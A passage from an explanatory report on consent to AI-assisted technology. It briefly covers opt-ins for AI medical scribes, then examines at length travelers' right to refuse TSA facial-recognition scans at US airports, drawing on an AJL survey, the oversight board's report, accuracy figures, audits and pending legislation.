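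Lawrence and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, with information before the visit, confirmation in the room and an opt-in. They also suggest letting patients accept the scribe for routine visits and refuse it for mental health appointments. The message sent beforehand is the weak point. One of their physicians warned that people sometimes agree to such forms without reading them, and patients without internet access or fluent English may never get an explanation they can understand.

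Clinics could learn a lot from their own records if they logged patients' answers honestly. If one doctor reports no refusals in 1,000 visits and a colleague with similar patients reports 80, the difference probably lies in how they ask. With the patients' permission, a manager could sit in on a few of each doctor's appointments to compare their approaches.

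## Refusing a face scan at US airports

Airport security officers spend only seconds with each traveler, so they have even less time than clinicians to explain the option to refuse. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency that screens passengers at US airports, photographs travelers at its checkpoints and uses software to compare their faces with their IDs. Travelers can decline the photo, but they have to say so before an officer takes it.

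### What the camera compares

The TSA's device reads a passport or driver's license and takes a live photo. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025), a report from the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), an American group that campaigns on the harms of AI, explains the next steps. Software turns the live photo into a faceprint, a mathematical representation of the face, and compares it with one made from the photo on the ID. If the two are similar enough, the device confirms the traveler's identity. Otherwise, the traveler may have to try again or have an officer check the ID by hand.

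The TSA says it deletes the photos except in limited cases, according to The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns*.

The agency also runs Touchless ID, a program for members of PreCheck, its faster lane for travelers it has already vetted. *TSA's face scan is two programs* (van der Velde, 2026) points out that news reports often confuse the two face scan programs.

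| | Checkpoint camera | Touchless ID |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the face with | The photo on the traveler's own ID | A gallery of government photos of people due to fly that day |
| Default | Taking part | Not taking part |
| Where | Hundreds of airports | 65 airports |

Touchless ID is more intrusive because the chance of matching the wrong person rises with the size of the gallery, but people have to sign up for it. Those who do can still decline the photo at any point, though the TSA says the template made from an earlier government photo may stay in the gallery.

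### One traveler in the line

Suppose the teacher from the earlier examples is flying out of San Francisco and doesn't want a face scan. While she waits, she should see a sign telling her that she may decline. One traveler there in July 2024 found this information on a letter-size sheet beside the scanner, readable only from directly in front, while dozens of screens around the line showed other things. A photo in the *Coalition Letter on Pausing TSA use of FRT* (2024) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group, shows barriers blocking the sign at Boston's Logan airport that year. Even a visible sign may not help much if it refers to "biometric identity technology" and never mentions facial recognition.

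A traveler hands over her ID at the podium and has to refuse the face scan before the officer starts the camera. She doesn't need a special phrase, since TSA's *Biometrics Technology* tells people to notify an officer if they prefer a standard ID check. The officer should then check her ID without taking a photo. According to TSA's *Facial Recognition Technology*, she won't face negative consequences for refusing. The agency also says it doesn't photograph anyone under 18.

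Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon declined a face scan at Reagan National Airport in Washington in 2023. Anchorage Daily News' *You can say no to a TSA face scan* (2023) reported that, according to his spokeswoman, he was told refusing would cause a significant delay, but there was no delay. Such a warning might lead a less confident traveler with a flight to catch to accept the scan.

Refusing the scan covers less than travelers might expect. Some of those who wrote to the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) noticed that the camera pointed at the line and could capture their faces in the background of other people's photos. A few objected that officers still scanned their IDs, including the photo, during the manual check.

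Some travelers can't refuse the scan and still get through. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, described a procedure under which noncitizens without acceptable ID must go through face matching or be turned away. The Post Millennial's *DHS inspector general finds that Biden-Harris border agencies did not fully assess* quotes the department's statement.

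### What travelers told the Algorithmic Justice League

AJL began collecting accounts in 2023 through a survey on its website, which it publicized on social media and in newsletters. By June 2, 2025, it had 864 responses, of which Buolamwini and colleagues analyzed 420, covering 91 airports. They left out flights before March 2024, when the TSA considered the program fully operational, because the agency might have fixed earlier problems. They also excluded accounts of border crossings and airlines' boarding gates.

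Of the 420 travelers, 187 had seen a sign about the right to refuse, and 109 said they had received clear information about the program. Only about 12 of the 233 who hadn't seen a sign felt clearly informed, so travelers who missed the signs rarely learned about the program at the checkpoint in any other way. Only four travelers (1%) said an officer had asked for their consent.

The table shows what happened to the 411 travelers who made clear whether they had asked to refuse.

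| What happened | Travelers |
|---|---|
| They asked and avoided the scan | 195 |
| They asked and did not avoid it | 29 |
| They asked and weren't sure of the result | 13 |
| They didn't know they could refuse | 83 |
| The scan happened before they could ask | 48 |
| They felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences | 35 |
| They did not ask and gave none of these reasons | 8 |

Of the travelers who asked to refuse, 82% succeeded. Some had to persist. 56 travelers wrote that an officer discouraged or pressured them after they asked, and another 29 were told it was "too late" to refuse. In 23 accounts the officer gave false information, such as that the scan was mandatory, that refusing would put the traveler on a list, or that the officer would call the police.

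### How far to trust the survey

These travelers chose to respond, and many probably heard of the survey from a group that was telling people to refuse. So the share who asked to opt out, more than half, is surely far higher than among passengers in general.

Self-selection can also distort the failure rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 travelers ask to refuse and officers turn down 40 of them. If a quarter of those 40 fill in the survey out of annoyance, and 5% of the other 960 fill it in, the group receives 10 reports of failure and 48 of success. The survey would show a failure rate of 17%, when the true rate is 4%.

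The survey may also understate the problem, because people who know AJL's campaign are better prepared to insist than ordinary passengers, and officers might deter a larger share of ordinary passengers from refusing. If the accounts are honest, the survey therefore establishes that some officers obstruct refusals, but not how often.

The finding that officers rarely ask is much harder to explain away. If officers had asked one traveler in five, those travelers would have to be about 26 times less likely than the others to fill in the survey to produce the 1% result. People who had a polite conversation may well respond less often because they have less to complain about, but a difference that large is implausible. Some accounts now attribute the 1% figure to DHS, an error that van der Velde corrects.

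More travelers are probably unaware of their right to refuse than the survey suggests, since its respondents had at some point found a campaign page about it. Of the five steps, finding the opt-out most clearly fails at the checkpoint.

The government could get better figures cheaply by using the undercover testers it already sends through checkpoints to see whether officers catch hidden weapons. Testers at randomly chosen airports could refuse the photo and record whether they saw a sign, what the officer said and whether the camera took their picture anyway.

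### The Oversight Board's report

In May 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that examines how security programs affect people's rights, published a staff report on the TSA's cameras. It had taken six years. The report recommended that the scans remain voluntary and that the TSA be more open about them, according to EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025).

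News outlets drew different conclusions from the report. The Washington Times (2025) called it a relatively clean bill of health, noting that the Board considered face matching better than human screeners at comparing faces with IDs. Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of Congressional push for TSA biometrics reform* put more weight on the report's warnings about poor transparency and unclear consent practices. Both accounts are fair, because software can be good at matching faces even if travelers don't know they can refuse. The staff also wanted the TSA to expand the program only if the benefits outweighed the added privacy risks.

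The TSA received 97 complaints about face scans between May 2023 and February 2024, when it was getting roughly 2,000 reports of all kinds every day. The low number offers little reassurance, because the TSA's complaint system had no category for facial recognition, and people who don't know they could have refused have no reason to complain about not being told.

The report also found that the DHS chief privacy officer had not reviewed the TSA's compliance, although a department directive required it. The directive also gave US citizens a right to refuse face recognition outside law enforcement. DHS removed the directive from its website in February 2025 and did not clarify to the Board whether it still applied, so the staff asked the department to state its position. The TSA's own pages still described the scans as optional, but that is a weaker guarantee than a directive binding the whole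 department.

The TSA had already said that it was updating the screens on its devices to tell travelers clearly that they may decline the scan. A message on the screen is more useful than a paper sign beside it, provided it appears before the officer starts the camera.

### The TSA's case

The agency argues that automated ID checks improve security and reduce bottlenecks. The evidence on accuracy is good. In the Board's figures for 2024, West Africans had the highest rate of wrongful rejection, at 0.21% of genuine travelers, or about one in 500. That was only 9% above the average across groups. The rate of wrongly accepting someone else's face varied more, and was over five times as high for the worst-affected group as for the least affected.

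There is less evidence of benefits. In November 2024, twelve senators from both parties wrote that the TSA had not shown that it needed the technology to catch fake documents, shorten waits or stop terrorists. HuffPost's *Why You Can (And Should) Opt Out Of TSA Facial Recognition* reports that a TSA spokesperson, when asked about impostors, said there had been "situations" involving them at checkpoints but did not say how many the cameras had caught. The article also quotes Jennifer King, who led the Stanford study of chatbot privacy policies. She says the TSA is vague about what it does with the data, and she declines the scan every time.

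Security is also the best argument against having an opt-out. A man traveling on his brother's passport can decline the photo and hope that a tired officer won't notice the difference, just as attackers would be among the first to opt out of AI companies' abuse logs. As long as anyone can refuse, the camera mainly catches impostors who don't know they can refuse or fear that refusing will look suspicious. The TSA could reduce this weakness by having officers check refusers' IDs more carefully, though that would be hard to reconcile with its promise of no negative consequences. Without a count of impostors, nobody outside the agency can judge whether the problem is large enough to justify a mandatory scan.

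The refusal rate is harder to establish than the software's accuracy. As with AI note-takers, a low rate would show acceptance only if travelers knew they could refuse, so it would help to compare rates at airports with and without prominent signs.

Telling everyone would take time. If an officer sees 150 travelers an hour (an invented but plausible number), a two-second sentence to each takes five minutes of every hour. Officers under pressure to keep the line moving will tend to drop it, an example of street-level bureaucracy. A sign at the start of the line would take none of their time.

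### Refusing again on every flight

A spoken refusal leaves no record for the TSA's systems to look up later, so it doesn't carry over to the next flight. If the teacher flies ten times a year, she has to refuse ten times, to a different officer each time, and she can be scanned if her attention lapses once.

The TSA could store the preference, for example in a PreCheck member's profile, and show it to the officer when the ID goes into the reader. But some people would reasonably prefer to refuse each time, because the agency would otherwise hold a list of people who refuse face scans. Some of the travelers who wrote to AJL were already worried about ending up on such a list.

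Travelers have an advantage over chatbot users because they can usually see whether the officer obeyed, though 13 people couldn't tell. They still have to rely on the TSA for what happens to the data afterwards.

### What has changed since

In September 2026 the DHS inspector general published a summary of an audit of the face-matching program. The audit found a "significant weakness" in the protection of passengers' data, but the detailed findings remain classified, according to the EFF article *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* (Cope and Ladun, 2026). *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a vendor could extract images of travelers' passports and driver's licenses without the TSA knowing, though this isn't evidence that the vendor did so.

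Cope and Ladun see the audit as bad news for people who don't opt out, but it may also be bad news for those who do. The images Kimery describes come from IDs, and officers may still scan the ID of someone who refuses the photo.

The TSA used face matching at 16 airports in early 2023 and at more than 250 by May 2025, and it planned to reach over 430. In September 2026, *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Liang, 2026) reported that the agency was introducing biometric e-gates. Automated gates could make refusing harder, because under the official rule travelers decline by telling an officer. Those who decline would need a staffed lane nearby and a sign directing them to it before they reach the gate.

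The Record's *US surveillance watchdog says expanded use of facial recognition at airports should be voluntary* reports that Merkley has warned that the TSA will make the scans mandatory. That hasn't happened. Travelers can still decline, almost certainly without major repercussions, as Miller (2026) wrote on November 29 in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*.

However, the right rests on agency policy, which a future administrator could change without asking Congress. The Traveler Privacy Protection Act, which a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would put the right to opt out into law. On its campaign page *Stop the Spread of Facial Recognition at Airports*, Fight for the Future urges people to support the act. It was still in committee in September 2026, according to *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), a post on the small blog Bureaucracy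 Times. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
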